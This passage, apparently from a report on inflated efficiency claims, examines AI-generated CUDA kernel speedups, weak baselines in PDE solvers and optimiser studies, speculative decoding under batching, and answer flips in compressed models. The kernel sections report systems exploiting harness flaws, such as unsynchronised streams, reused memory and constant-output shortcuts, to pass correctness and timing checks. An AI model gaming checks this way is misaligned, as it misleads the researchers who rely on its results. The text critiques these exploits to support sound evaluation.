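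That range describes the extreme end of the results. The paper's abstract gives a median speedup of 1.52 over the 186 tasks, out of 250, that the system had "successfully" optimised. A task counts as successful if the new kernel is at least as fast as the baseline. This rule selects tasks by their speedup and then takes the median speedup, which therefore cannot fall below 1 however poor the other kernels are. Lange and colleagues also give medians over all tasks, some of them against torch.compile, PyTorch's built-in optimiser:

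| Tasks | Baseline | Median, all tasks | Median, successful tasks | Successful tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All levels | PyTorch | 1.34 | 1.52 | 186 of 250 |
| Level 1 | PyTorch | 1.13 | 1.52 | 63 of 100 |
| Level 3 | torch.compile | 0.92 | 1.51 | 19 of 50 |

The last row shows how much the median can depend on which results are counted. On complete architectures, the typical result was slower than torch.compile's automatic output, but the median over successes alone was a 51% gain in speed. The abstract states that its median covers only successes, but the introduction mentions all 250 operations and then gives a "median speedup of 1.52x" without that condition.

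Two days after the date on the paper, Sakana conceded a more basic problem, that the system had exploited a memory flaw in the harness to get some of its kernels past the correctness check. Scrapbox's *AI CUDA Engineer* (2025), a page of notes, reproduces the statement and dates it to 22 February. Sakana credited a reader who posts as main_horse with testing the kernels and finding the problem. It apologised, said it had made the harness more robust, and promised a revised paper. According to Halfacree, Sakana had already thrown out some early results because the system was reusing output from a previous PyTorch run. The developers therefore knew about this kind of failure but still missed a case of it.

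Keeping only the fastest of many kernels makes such failures much more likely to reach the results. If 1% of generated kernels triggered an exploit, and the attempts were independent, a task with 40 attempts would have a 33% chance of including at least one such kernel. That kernel would probably look fastest, so the search would keep it. Sakana's statement does not include the number of affected tasks. A few wrong values usually change a median only slightly, so the reported median of 1.52 may be close to correct, but the largest speedups are the most likely to be false.

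### CUDA-L1

In July 2025 a team called DeepReinforce announced CUDA-L1, a language model trained by reinforcement learning with measured speedup as the reward. The paper's first abstract, still visible on the *CUDA-L1* page of the model-sharing site Hugging Face, gives speedups on Nvidia's A100 processor averaging 17.7 across all 250 KernelBench tasks and peaking at 449. It also gives averages between 13.9 and 19.0 on five other processors.

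An outside tester wrote on the same page that a group of enthusiasts had found severe benchmarking errors and poor baselines in every problem they examined. The tester had picked five problems at random. After correcting the timing and removing optimisations that PyTorch users can already turn on, the tester found speedups below 1.5x. The CUDA-L1 team replied that it had fixed the timing and added stronger baselines.

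The revised version of *CUDA-L1* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports a mean speedup of 3.12, a median of 1.42 and a peak of 120. The ICLR version gives the same mean and median. Unlike Sakana's 1.52, these figures cover all 250 tasks, counting the one failure as zero. The median is close to the 1.34 that Sakana reported over all tasks, though the two teams used different processors.

### Faulty timing and correctness checks

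The main timing error involved CUDA streams, which are separate queues of work on the same processor. KernelBench started and stopped its clock on the main stream. If a program moved its work to another stream, the clock could stop while the work was still running. Li and colleagues found that 82 of the 250 programs in their initial implementation used this loophole, which produced an overall speedup of 18x. The fix makes the clock wait for every stream to finish.

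DeepReinforce's *CUDA-L1* (2025), an online summary of the work, calls those 18-fold speedups "entirely fake". The revised paper presents the loophole as something the team discovered during training. But the 18-fold figure is almost the same as the 17.7-fold speedup in the first abstract, so the loophole probably accounts for most of the original headline speedup. METR had already run into the problem in its own KernelBench study, where it discarded 17 solutions because it could not time multiple streams reliably.

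Repeating the measurement doesn't help with this kind of error. Li and colleagues describe running each candidate for 30 minutes during training, on a processor with no other jobs, and rechecking large speedups on a second processor. Those are sensible precautions against random noise, but a clock that stops early will do so every time. If the team used the same timing code on the five other processors, the similar averages there were only weak confirmation.

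Other exploits defeat the correctness check. Some CUDA-L1 programs stored an earlier output and returned it when a new input arrived at the same memory address, and a few passed because their results stayed within the permitted numerical error. *KernelBench v0.1*, an update to the benchmark from Stanford's Scaling Intelligence Lab, describes kernels that do nothing. These can pass because the harness may read their output from memory that still holds the reference program's correct answer. METR removed one suspiciously fast solution that seemed to work this way. Automated screening misses some exploits; DeepSeek R1 identified a little over 60% when Li and colleagues used it to look for them.

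The update also recommends comparing a kernel's time with the limits of the hardware. The lab's example multiplies two 4096 × 4096 matrices of 16-bit numbers on an Nvidia H100:

- By the standard method, the multiplication takes 2 × 4096³, or about 137 billion, arithmetic operations. The H100 can do at most about 990 trillion per second, so the arithmetic needs at least 0.138 milliseconds.
- Reading both matrices and writing the result moves about 96 megabytes. At 3.35 terabytes per second, this needs at least 0.029 milliseconds.

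The processor can do both at once, so the floor is the larger figure, 0.138 milliseconds. Any faster time means something is wrong. The floor also limits the possible speedup. If PyTorch took 0.2 milliseconds, no correct kernel could be more than 1.45 times as fast, and a reader could reject a claimed tenfold speedup without seeing the code.

The check can miss false claims, because an exploit may still produce a time above the floor. It can also raise false alarms if the analyst calculates the floor from the operations in the reference program when the answer needs fewer. For example, one KernelBench task multiplies a diagonal matrix, which is zero everywhere off the diagonal, by an ordinary matrix, both 4096 × 4096. The reference does a full matrix multiplication, but the answer needs only one multiplication per entry. With 32-bit numbers, the true floor is about 0.04 milliseconds, the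 time needed to read one matrix and write another.

An accurate timing can mislead when the task is too small. The Scaling Intelligence Lab found that dozens of level 1 and level 2 tasks finished within microseconds on an H100, so the fixed time needed to launch a kernel could make up most of the measured time. A program that only launches fewer kernels might show a speedup that would shrink on larger inputs. The lab resized these tasks to take between 1 and 15 milliseconds, which made one of them take about 530 times as long.

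### Weak baselines

A correctly measured speedup may reflect slow reference code more than good new code. KernelBench starts from plain PyTorch, and METR lists this as a limitation because large-scale applications typically start from highly optimised code.

On the diagonal matrix task, for example, CUDA-L1's version multiplies each row of the ordinary matrix by a single number and runs 64 times as fast as the reference. The improvement is real, but the new code is one short line of PyTorch that a competent programmer might well have written anyway. One of Sakana's largest speedups, about 57 times, came from the same task.

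CUDA-L1's peak speedup of 120 comes from a task whose answer is always zero. The reference program performs a convolution, replaces every positive value with zero, and then does the same to every negative value. CUDA-L1's program returns zeros without doing the computation. When Li and colleagues tested its optimisations in different combinations, this shortcut alone gave a speedup of 29, and every combination without it gave 1.0. They present the shortcut as a discovery that human programmers might overlook. It does show some mathematical insight, but it has no practical use because the network's output doesn't depend on its input. METR removed 45 of the 250 tasks from its version of the benchmark, including tasks with constant outputs.

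Some speedups come from giving a standard feature to the AI-written code but not to the baseline. CUDA Graphs records a sequence of kernel launches so that a program can replay them with less overhead. On an LSTM, an older type of neural network, CUDA-L1's code was 3.4 times as fast as the baseline, but its other optimisations gave no speedup without CUDA Graphs. The outside tester argued that either both programs should use the feature or neither should. When Li and colleagues added it to the baseline, CUDA-L1's median speedup fell from 1.42 to 1.20. Its code was more than 1% faster on 147 of the 229 tasks they could compare, down from 226 of 250.

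A more sophisticated baseline isn't always harder to beat. On small tasks, torch.compile can be slower than ordinary PyTorch because of its overhead, and CUDA-L1's median speedup over torch.compile was 1.72x. The fairest baseline for each task is probably the fastest version a user could get without the new method.

*CudaForge* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) examined the programs that the CUDA-L1 team released and found that nine of the ten with the largest speedups only rearrange PyTorch code and contain no custom CUDA kernel. Other programs try a custom kernel and fall back on PyTorch's own if it fails, which yields a correct answer and a speedup of about 1. Zhang and colleagues were introducing a competing system, so they had a reason to look for faults. Their evidence also contains a discrepancy, because the program they print for the 120-fold speedup still performs the convolution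 that the shortcut is supposed to skip.

The CUDA-L1 abstract describes speedups across "250 CUDA kernels", which a reader could easily take as evidence that the model is good at writing kernels. It therefore matters whether the faster code contains a new kernel, though this may not matter to someone who just wants faster code.

### Means pulled up by extreme values

Suppose ten tasks each take 10 milliseconds in PyTorch. A new system makes nine of them 1.2 times as fast and the tenth 100 times as fast.

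| Summary of the ten speedups | Result |
|---|---|
| Mean | 11.08 |
| Geometric mean (tenth root of the product) | 1.87 |
| Median | 1.20 |
| Total time before, divided by total time after | 1.33 |

The mean speedup is about 11x, although nine of the ten tasks barely improved and the whole set runs only a third faster. Speedups have no upper limit, but the time saved on a task can't exceed the time it originally took. If the tenth kernel ran 1,000 times as fast as the original instead of about 100, it would save only another 0.09 milliseconds, but the mean would rise to 101x.

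The mean speedup can exceed 1 even when the total running time increases. If one 10-millisecond task becomes twice as fast and another becomes half as fast, the mean speedup is 1.25, but the total time rises from 20 to 25 milliseconds.

In CUDA-L1's corrected results, as in the ten-task example, a few large speedups raise the mean. The ten largest add up to 334, which is 43% of the total for all 250 tasks. The other 240 tasks have a mean speedup of about 1.86, compared with 3.12 for the full set.

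The choice of average also affects comparisons between processors. DeepReinforce concludes from a mean speedup of 3.85 that its optimisations work particularly well on the H100. One task on the H100 has a speedup of 368, and without it the mean would be 2.39. By median speedup, the H100 ranks third of the five processors tested, at 1.32 compared with 1.42 for the A100.

The median has the opposite weakness, since a system that made 49% of tasks ten times as fast and left the others unchanged would have a median speedup of 1. METR uses the geometric mean, which reduces the influence of extreme values without ignoring them. If every attempt at a task was slower than the reference, METR counts the speedup as 1, reasonably assuming that a user would keep the old code. After removing flawed tasks and taking the best result for each task from all the models it tested, METR found an average speedup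 of 2.01 and a peak of 30. These gains are substantial, though the peak is well below those in the Sakana and CUDA-L1 papers.

### How much a faster kernel speeds up a program

Even a correct speedup for a kernel applies only to the part of the program that uses it. If the kernel accounts for a share f of the running time and becomes s times as fast, Amdahl's law gives the speedup of the whole program:

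program speedup = 1 / ((1 − f) + f/s)

For a kernel that takes up 40% of the running time, the results are:

| Kernel speedup | Running time saved | Program speedup |
|---|---|---|
| 1.235 | 7.6% | 1.08 |
| 1.42 (CUDA-L1's median) | 11.8% | 1.13 |
| 3.12 (its corrected mean) | 27.2% | 1.37 |
| 17.7 (its first reported mean) | 37.7% | 1.61 |
| 120 (its corrected peak) | 39.7% | 1.66 |

In the first row, a kernel that is 1.235 times as fast takes 19% less time. Because the kernel accounts for 40% of the running time, the total saving is 7.6%, not the roughly 9% you get by multiplying 23.5% by 40%. In the rows further down, the saving could not exceed 40% even if the kernel were infinitely fast. If the kernel took up only 1% of the running time, making it 120 times as fast would save just under 1%.

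Amdahl's law can also help check a speedup claim for a whole program. Lange and colleagues report a speedup of up to 1.44 times for ResNet18, an image-recognition network, mainly from fusing an addition with the simple operation that follows it. If nothing else changed, those two operations must have taken at least about 31% of the original running time, which an engineer could confirm by profiling the network.

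Finding a faster kernel also costs money. METR estimates that using OpenAI's o3-mini to optimise a KernelBench task paid for itself after the code had run for an average of 27 hours on an H100. If that code took up 40% of a larger program's running time, the program would have to run for about 68 hours to recover the cost.

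## Weak baselines and favourable test conditions in efficiency claims

CUDA-L1's advantage shrank when its baseline could also use CUDA Graphs, but one system is not enough to tell how common weak baselines are. The best count comes from research on partial differential equations, which describe how quantities such as a fluid's speed and pressure change over space and time. Engineers usually solve these equations by dividing space into a grid and calculating the changes in small time steps. A neural network trained on many such solutions can approximate a new one much more directly, and papers often report that this is hundreds or thousands of times as fast.

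### Two rules for a fair speed comparison

*Weak baselines and reporting biases lead to overoptimism in machine learning* (McGreivy and Hakim, 2024) proposes two rules for these comparisons. The two methods should be compared at equal accuracy or equal running time, and the baseline should be an efficient numerical method for the equation in question.

The first rule matters because a numerical solver can run faster at lower accuracy. In a typical two-dimensional flow simulation, making the grid four times coarser in each direction leaves a sixteenth of the points and usually allows time steps four times as long, so the run needs about 1/64 of the work. Without the rule, a researcher could truthfully report a roughly 64-fold speedup just by coarsening the grid. MLPerf, an industry benchmark, applies the same principle to training by timing each system until it reaches a fixed quality.

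The second rule matters because numerical methods for the same equation can differ in speed by orders of magnitude. One well-known paper reported that its learned solver was 40 to 80 times as fast as a finite-volume method, a common general technique. McGreivy and Hakim found that, on a graphics processor, a method better suited to that problem was more than 80 times as fast as the same baseline.

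One review searched for every paper available by April 2023 that used machine learning to solve a fluid-related equation and compared its speed with a standard method. Of the 82 papers found, 76 claimed that machine learning was faster. Sixty of those 76 (79%) broke at least one of the review's rules for a fair comparison, two were doubtful, and 14 seemed fair. The fair ones tended to report smaller gains.

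The ratings depend on two specialists' opinion of what counts as efficient, although the specialists gave papers the benefit of the doubt when unsure. They wrote to the papers' authors and received 15 replies, six from authors who disagreed with them, and changed six ratings as a result.

Their reproductions are stronger evidence. They took ten of the papers and ran a better baseline for each. The standard method won in seven cases, and in nine the new baseline was at least 100 times as fast as the old one. These are five of the ten:

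| Problem | Published result for the learned solver | Result with a stronger baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Two-dimensional fluid flow (Fourier neural operator) | 1,000 times faster | 7 times faster |
| Two-dimensional fluid flow (another learned solver) | 80 times faster | slightly slower |
| One-dimensional advection | 24 times faster | 10 times slower |
| Two-dimensional Poisson equation | 12 times faster | 35 to 500 times slower |
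| One-dimensional Burgers' equation | 4 to 8 times fewer unknowns | 2 to 4 times fewer unknowns |

McGreivy and Hakim did not choose the ten papers at random. They mainly chose highly cited work on one- and two-dimensional problems with regular shapes. Efficient classical methods are probably easiest to apply to such problems, so the 7 in 10 figure may not hold for the rest of the field. Some of the remaining gains may also overstate the networks' advantage. For example, the sevenfold speedup in the first row compares a network on a graphics processor with a classical solver on a laptop's ordinary processor.

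### Negative results that go unreported

Only four of the 82 papers reported that machine learning did worse than the standard method. McGreivy and Hakim also read the abstracts of 232 papers that cite a prominent learned solver and mention experimental results. The results were all positive in 220 abstracts, mixed in 12, and all negative in none.

To test whether the methods simply work well, McGreivy and Hakim looked at physics-informed neural networks, which nearly everyone in the field knows to be slow. These networks usually take hours or days to reach good accuracy on a problem that a standard solver finishes in seconds or minutes. In a sample of 60 papers that use them on fluid equations and measure their accuracy against a standard solver, only seven mention relative speed, five of them in the abstract. Of the 76 papers that claim to outperform a standard solver, 61 mention relative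 speed in the abstract.

The contrast is partly due to selection, because the group of 76 included only papers that compared speeds. Researchers who use physics-informed networks may also think the networks' slowness is too well known to mention. But a newcomer who read all 60 papers would find almost nothing about the method's main disadvantage.

McGreivy and Hakim found three papers that reported an unfavourable comparison with a stronger baseline in the main text but mentioned only a weaker baseline in the abstract. They acknowledge that their evidence of biased reporting is not proof.

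Later work has adopted the rules. *Breakeven complexity* (2026) turns the first into a procedure: the evaluator runs the classical solver at many grid sizes and time steps, then takes the setting that needs the least computation while keeping the error no larger than the network's. Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Classical, Machine Learning, and Hybrid Solvers for Partial Differential Equations*, reran a learned solver whose original paper had no classical baseline. On a heat problem, the network took 28 milliseconds per query and a standard solver took 4.35. The problem had only 47 unknowns, so this doesn't show how the network would do on one that takes a lot of computation to solve. Huang and colleagues still cite the 2024 count as the most direct evidence on weak baselines, so it is hard to tell whether practice has improved.

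### Untuned baselines in language model training

A baseline can use the right algorithm and still be weak because nobody has tuned it. AdamW has been the usual optimiser (the algorithm that adjusts a model's parameters during training) for language models, and papers on newer optimisers typically claim to train models 1.4 to 2 times as fast as AdamW. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (Wen, Hall and colleagues, 2025) tested AdamW and ten alternatives on models with 130 million to 1.2 billion parameters.

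Several of the earlier papers had taken AdamW's learning rate, which controls the size of each update, from the published recipe for GPT-3. Wen and colleagues found that tuning this one setting made AdamW almost twice as fast on a model with about 100 million parameters. That is about as large as the speedup claimed for most of the new optimisers.

Giving both optimisers the same settings is unfair because their best settings can differ, even when the optimisers are fairly similar. AdamW, for example, works best with a weight decay of about 0.1, while Lion works best with about 0.6. (Weight decay shrinks the parameters slightly at every step.) Wen and colleagues therefore tuned each optimiser separately. They changed one setting at a time, kept any change that clearly helped, and repeated this until nothing improved. This would have taken too much compute for the largest models, so they extrapolated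 the best settings from smaller ones.

They measured speed by the amount of training data needed to reach a given loss, which is the model's average error in predicting text. For each model size they fitted a curve to AdamW's results:

L(D) = αD^(−B) + β

D is the number of training tokens, and α, B and β are constants fitted to the data. If a new optimiser reaches a given loss after 10 billion tokens, and the curve shows that AdamW would need 13 billion, the speedup is 1.3.

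No optimiser achieved a speedup above about 1.4 on this measure, and the largest gains came on the smallest models. At 1.2 billion parameters, the best speedup was about 1.1. Models of that size averaged 67.15% on standard benchmarks when trained with AdamW and 66.98% when trained with Muon, a leading alternative. Soap is another optimiser, and Soap's developers had tuned AdamW separately in their own paper. They claimed a speedup of only 1.4, the claim closest to what Wen and colleagues measured.

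A speedup in tokens also overstates the speedup in time, because Muon and similar optimisers do more work per step. Wen and colleagues cite evidence that a good implementation can keep this overhead below 10%. With an overhead near that limit, a 1.1-fold speedup in tokens would save almost no time.

These results may not settle which optimiser is best. A concurrent study by Semenov and colleagues ranked them differently, with Mars ahead of Muon. Wen and colleagues think the main reason is that the other group's most carefully tuned experiments used much smaller batches of training data, which make each update noisier and favour optimisers that average out noise. The ranking can also change during a run, because the loss curves cross as the learning rate falls, so stopping a comparison early may give the wrong ranking. 1.2 billion parameters is also small by current standards, so the decline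 from 1.4 to 1.1 is only weak evidence about the largest models.

### Speculative decoding and batch size

Some speedups are real but depend heavily on the test conditions. A language model normally writes one token at a time, and for each token the processor must read the model's parameters from memory. When the model serves a single user, this reading takes longer than the arithmetic, so much of the processor's capacity goes unused. Speculative decoding uses this spare capacity by having a small, fast model draft a few tokens, which the large model then checks in a single pass. The large model keeps the drafted tokens before the first one it rejects, then adds one of its own. In theory, this changes the speed without changing the distribution of outputs.

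Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Speculative Decoding*, give the standard formula for the expected gain:

speedup = (1 − α^(k+1)) / ((1 − α)(kc + 1))

Here k is the number of drafted tokens, α is the probability that the large model accepts a drafted token, and c is the small model's time per token divided by the large model's. Each round produces (1 − α^(k+1)) / (1 − α) tokens on average and takes as long as kc + 1 steps of the large model.

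Liu and colleagues report figures for two pairs of models on school mathematics problems, with three drafted tokens per round. For a 70-billion-parameter Llama model with a 1-billion-parameter drafter, α is 0.75 and c is 0.125. Each round yields 2.73 tokens in the time of 1.375 steps of the larger model, a speedup of 1.99. For Qwen3-8B with a 0.6-billion-parameter drafter, α is higher, at 0.81, but c is 0.375. The speedup is only 1.41 because the drafter is slower relative to the larger model.

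The 1 in the formula is the time needed to check four positions, and it is correct only if this takes no longer than writing one token. That is roughly true for a single user. But servers usually process many requests at once, and this number is the batch size. When it is large, the arithmetic units are already busy, so checking drafted tokens takes time away from other requests. In the extreme case, checking four positions takes as long as writing four tokens. The Llama example then produces 2.73 tokens in the time of 4.375 steps, so the speedup of 1.99 falls to 0.62, which is a slowdown.

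Measurements mostly follow this pattern. The methods in the table are versions of EAGLE, which attaches a small drafting component to the large model.

| Study | Test | Speedup at batch size 1 | Speedup at a larger batch size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *AgentSpec* | Qwen3-8B, coding agent | over 2.5 | below 1 (above 32) |
| Liu and colleagues | Llama 3.1 8B, school mathematics | 1.73 | 1.21 (128) |
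| Liu and colleagues | Llama 3 70B, chat | 1.96 | 1.72 (32) |
| Liu and colleagues | Llama 3 70B, chat, 21 drafted tokens | 2.03 | below 1 (64) |

Wang and colleagues were introducing a competing method, AgentSpec, so they had a reason to show that existing methods fail at large batches. They report that AgentSpec stays faster than ordinary decoding, with a speedup of up to 2.02. Liu and colleagues had no competing method to promote, and with three drafted tokens they found a smaller but still positive gain at large batches. The last row of their results suggests that the choice of drafting settings could produce either result. Drafting 21 tokens in a branching tree gave the best speedup for a single user, but the large model rejected about 90% of them, and at a batch size of 64 checking them took more time than it saved.

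*Efficient Speculative Decoding for Llama at Scale* (Tang, Fu and colleagues, 2025) reports an exception. On the software that Meta uses to serve its Llama models, speedups were 1.4 to 2.0 times at large batch sizes. Llama 3.1 8B gained more at large batches than at small ones, while the much larger Llama 4 Maverick gained less. The paper points out that with long inputs, the processor spends much of its time reading stored information about earlier text, so it can have spare arithmetic capacity even when the batch is large. Meta's engineers also contributed to the speedups by rewriting much of the software around the drafting step to keep the processors busy.

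According to Liu and colleagues, most earlier evaluations used a batch size of one. That is a reasonable test for someone running a model on their own computer, but a poor guide for a company with many users. Meta's batches range from one to over 100, so its system drafts larger trees when traffic is light and fewer tokens when it is heavy. Verma (2026) argues in *Inference for Reasoning Models* that a figure for tokens per second is incomplete without the type of workload and the number of simultaneous requests, and the same is true of a speedup.

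### How the choice of cost changes the ranking

Which of two methods ranks as more efficient can also depend on which resource is measured. Llama 4 Maverick has about 400 billion parameters, nearly six times as many as Llama 3.3 70B, so it needs more memory. But Maverick does less arithmetic per token, because it uses only about 17 billion of its parameters for each one, while Llama 3.3 70B uses all 70 billion.

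*Cost-Accuracy Trade-offs* (Huang and Stuart, 2026) compares a neural network with an efficient classical solver on Darcy flow, which describes a fluid seeping through porous ground. At equal accuracy, the classical solver needed far fewer arithmetic operations. But at low to moderate accuracy, the network ran slightly faster on ordinary processors, and about ten times faster again on a graphics processor. The network mostly performs large, regular calculations, which modern hardware does very efficiently.

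The classical solver ran on a single processor core in these tests, so the larger gap reflects the hardware as well as the method. Huang and Stuart describe their timings as results for particular implementations and machines. In a second test, on fluid flow, both methods ran on both kinds of processor and needed broadly similar amounts of arithmetic, but the network was still about ten times as fast. On a 64 × 64 grid, the classical solver had to take 128 sequential steps for each unit of simulated time, while the network took one.

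Neither comparison includes energy or money, and including them could change the ranking again. Suppose a classical solver needs 100 million operations and does 1 billion per second on a processor core that draws 10 watts and rents for $0.05 an hour. A network with 5 million parameters needs 1 billion operations and does 100 billion per second on a graphics processor that draws 300 watts and rents for $2 an hour.

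| Cost measure | Classical solver | Network | Cheaper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned parameters | 0 | 5 million | solver |
| Arithmetic operations | 100 million | 1 billion | solver |
| Running time | 0.1 seconds | 0.01 seconds | network |
| Energy | 1 joule | 3 joules | solver |
| Rent for a million queries | $1.39 | $5.56 | solver |

A paper about the network could report a tenfold speedup even though each answer costs four times as much. But if the graphics processor could handle ten queries at once in the same 0.01 seconds, the network would use 0.3 joules per query and cost $0.56 per million queries, making it better on energy and cost as well as speed.

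Accuracy limits all of these comparisons. In the Darcy tests, the network's error levelled off at around 0.5%, and increasing the training set from 4,000 to 8,000 examples only reduced it from 0.56% to 0.49%. The network's speed does not help an engineer who needs a smaller error, which a classical solver can reach with a finer grid.

### Training costs left out of the headline

Huang and Stuart deliberately leave out the cost of training, because it becomes negligible per query if people use the network often enough. How often is enough can be surprising. The original paper on the Fourier neural operator, the network in the first row of the reproduction table, gives a running time of 0.005 seconds per query, compared with 2.2 seconds for the classical solver. This is a 440-fold speedup. The paper also describes an application that needed 30,000 queries. Huang and colleagues worked through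 its costs:

- The classical solver would take 30,000 × 2.2 seconds, or about 18.3 hours.
- The network would take 30,000 × 0.005 seconds, or 2.5 minutes, after about 12 hours of generating data and training.

The total speedup is about 1.5. The network's developers gave the time for data generation and training in the paper and described the whole process only as "still faster". But in the abstract they advertise a speedup of up to three orders of magnitude, and someone who reads only the abstract would expect the 18-hour job to take about a minute.

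McGreivy and Hakim recommend reporting the number of queries at which a network has paid for itself:

N = (C_data + C_train) / (t × (1 − 1/s))

C_data and C_train are the times spent generating data and training, t is the time the classical solver takes per query at equal accuracy, and s is the speedup per query. In this case N is about 20,000. If the training time stays the same, a larger speedup barely changes N, since 1/(1 − 1/s) is 1.11 for a tenfold speedup and 1.002 for a 440-fold one, so a faster network helps mainly if it also takes less time to train.

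The 2.2-second figure also breaks the first rule, because the classical solver ran at a higher accuracy than it needed to match the network. If the solver took only seven times as long as the network, as in McGreivy and Hakim's reproduction, it would need 0.035 seconds per query and finish all 30,000 in about 18 minutes. The network would still need its 12 hours of preparation, or somewhat less if the faster solver also generated the training data. With the full 12 hours, the network would break even after about 1.4 million queries.

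Huang and colleagues also measured the break-even point directly. They trained Fourier neural operators on Darcy flow and timed them on a graphics processor against a classical solver of matching accuracy on one processor core. With 1,000 training examples on a 64 × 64 grid, a network had to answer about 31,000 queries before it saved any time. On a 512 × 512 grid it had to answer about 920,000, because the finer grid made the network slower to train and run but hardly more accurate, and the classical solver could match it on a much coarser grid. With 500 examples or fewer on the finest grid, the network never broke even, because each query took the network 9.5 milliseconds and the classical solver 8.9.

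## What compressed models lose while average accuracy holds

Comparing methods at equal accuracy is a good rule, but two models with the same accuracy can still give different answers. This is a particular problem for compression, where a developer alters a model so that it needs fewer resources to run and then reports that its accuracy has barely changed.

The most common form of compression is quantization, which stores the model's parameters, or weights, at lower precision. Most models use 16 bits per weight. A 4-bit copy rounds each weight to one of sixteen values, which makes the model about a quarter of the size. Pruning instead removes some weights or whole layers. Other methods shrink the key-value cache, which stores information about every earlier token and so grows with the length of the text. Prompt compression deletes seemingly unimportant words from the input before the model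 processes it.

### The flip rate

Suppose a model answers 800 of 1,000 questions correctly. After compression, it gets 60 of those wrong but 55 of the other 200 right.

| | Compressed model right | Compressed model wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Original right | 740 | 60 |
| Original wrong | 55 | 145 |

Although 115 answers, or 11.5%, have changed between right and wrong, accuracy falls only from 80.0% to 79.5%, which a paper could easily call negligible. Someone who relied on the original model's correct answers would find that 7.5% of them are now wrong.

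Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy is Not All You Need*, called these changed answers "flips" and proposed reporting the flip rate alongside accuracy. They tested six quantization schemes on seven benchmarks. Accuracy stayed within about 2 points of the 16-bit originals, but up to 13.6% of answers flipped. As they pruned more of a Llama 2 model, its accuracy also changed little while its flips rose steadily.

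Nikolić, Hadi Zadeh and colleagues (2026), in *Displacement Is Not Direction*, write the relationship as an identity:

compressed score = original score + V(2f − 1)/N

N is the number of questions, V is the number of flips, and f is the share of flips that are improvements. In the example, V is 115 and f is 0.478, so accuracy changes by −0.005. When f is one half, accuracy stays the same no matter how many answers flip.

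Compression corrects almost as many answers as it spoils, even though a good model starts with more right answers than wrong ones and a four-option question has only one right answer. Dutta and colleagues explain this by the margin between the model's first and second choices. Compression introduces small errors, which mostly change answers with narrow margins, and models tend to have narrower margins when they are wrong. Compressing the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 with one 4-bit method changed 5.0% of its correct answers on a multiple-choice knowledge test and 13.2% of its incorrect ones. The incorrect answers that changed also became correct more often than chance would predict.

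Flip rates from different papers are hard to compare because researchers count different things. Dutta and colleagues leave out changes from one wrong answer to another; including them would raise their multiple-choice figures by 20% to 40%. Many papers give no flip rate in their headline claims. For example, *LightThinker++* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that condenses a model's reasoning as it works, and reports 70% lower peak token use with a 1% drop in accuracy. A drop that small could come with very few flips or a great many.

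Dutta and colleagues also wanted to show that flips matter to users, so they had GPT-4 grade the models' replies in 80 short conversations. After 4-bit compression by the same method, the 70-billion-parameter model's score fell from 7.43 to 7.02 out of ten, but the 13-billion-parameter model's score rose from 6.52 to 6.81. The researchers attribute gains like this to noise in the grading, which could equally explain part of the losses.

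### Flips between two runs of the same model

Even without compression, a model can give different answers to the same question on different runs. Computers round the results of arithmetic, and the rounding errors depend on the hardware, the software and which other requests the processor is handling at the same time. Researchers therefore need to compare the flip rate after compression with the flip rate between runs of the uncompressed model.

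In *When LLMs get significantly worse*, Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026) made this comparison at Amazon with Llama 3.1 8B and about 25,000 benchmark questions. They turned off random sampling, so in theory every run of the uncompressed model should have given identical answers.

| Change to the model or its setup | Flips | Loss of accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None (second run) | 1.31% | none |
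| Different software, hardware or number of processors | 2.4–2.8% | none |
| 8-bit weights (FP8 format) | 8.71% | none |
| 8-bit cache and attention | 9.03% | 0.79 points |
| 4-bit weights | 12.63% | 1.73 points |

The compressed models flipped far more often than the rerun, so ordinary noise does not explain most of their flips. But the two 8-bit versions in the table had nearly the same flip rate, and only one lost accuracy. Kübler and colleagues conclude that flips alone are a poor test of whether a model has got worse.

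Evaluators can test whether more than half of the flips are losses. If compression does no net harm, each flip is equally likely to be a loss or a gain. In the worked example, 60 of the 115 flips are losses, and at least that many would occur by chance about 35% of the time. A thousand questions are therefore too few to show that this model got worse. With the same flip rate and a true accuracy loss of half a percentage point, an evaluator would need roughly 12,000 questions for an even chance of detecting the loss at the usual 5% threshold.

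Comparing answers question by question also makes the test more sensitive. In the example, the standard error of the accuracy difference is about 1.1 points. An evaluator who treated the two scores as independent would get 1.8 points and miss more real losses.

*The Noise Floor of a Quantization Comparison* (Blagojevich and Sunderland, 2026) examines two models that choose from fixed options, such as which of 77 requests a bank customer is making. It counts every changed choice, including changes from one wrong option to another. Restarting the same model with the same settings changed between 0 and 0.92% of 2,400 decisions. Quantization to 8 bits changed 0.88% to 2.12%, and quantization to 4 bits changed 3.50% to 5.79%. The 4-bit effect is clearly larger than the variation between restarts, while the smallest 8-bit effects are about the same size as the largest restart effects.

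The noise is hard to measure. Three runs of one 4-bit model differed pairwise by 4, 22 and 22 decisions, so an evaluator who compared only the closest pair would have underestimated the noise by a factor of more than five. Engineers can remove much of it, but this slows the model down. In one test in *How Far Does Second-Order Linear Response Predict Quantization Mismatch?* (2026), a mode that fixes the order of the arithmetic ran at 0.55 times the normal throughput.

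Blagojevich and Sunderland also tested a 4-bit copy of their larger model on all 31,275 of their public questions. The copy takes up 17 gigabytes instead of 54. Its answers differed from the original's on 1,000 questions: 436 went from right to wrong, 430 from wrong to right, and 134 from one wrong option to another. The net loss was six questions, or 0.02 percentage points of accuracy.

Whether those 1,000 changes matter depends on how the model is used. Someone who only needs a certain share of correct decisions has lost almost nothing. A company that has already checked how the original model handles particular cases would have to repeat those checks on the compressed one.

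Most flips happen where the original model was unsure. Blagojevich and Sunderland's smaller model gave its top option a probability below 70% on 16.3% of questions, and these produced at least 86% of the flips in every compressed copy. *The Vulnerability Window* (2026) reports the same pattern in reward models, which score other models' answers. Close comparisons produced 89% to 100% of their flips. The pattern was weaker when language models acted as judges. One 4-bit judge flipped 37.6% of its verdicts, although the paper's noise model predicted 23.6%.

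A changed answer is less concerning if the original model was almost as likely to give a different one. This is less reassuring for refusals, because attackers may look for borderline requests.

### Instruction following and longer inputs

Some compressed models lose very little on practical tasks. Nikolić and colleagues tested 69 compressed versions of two models on coding, mathematics, tool use and instruction following. Eighteen of the 28 versions of one model and 22 of the 41 versions of the other kept at least 99% of the uncompressed model's average score.

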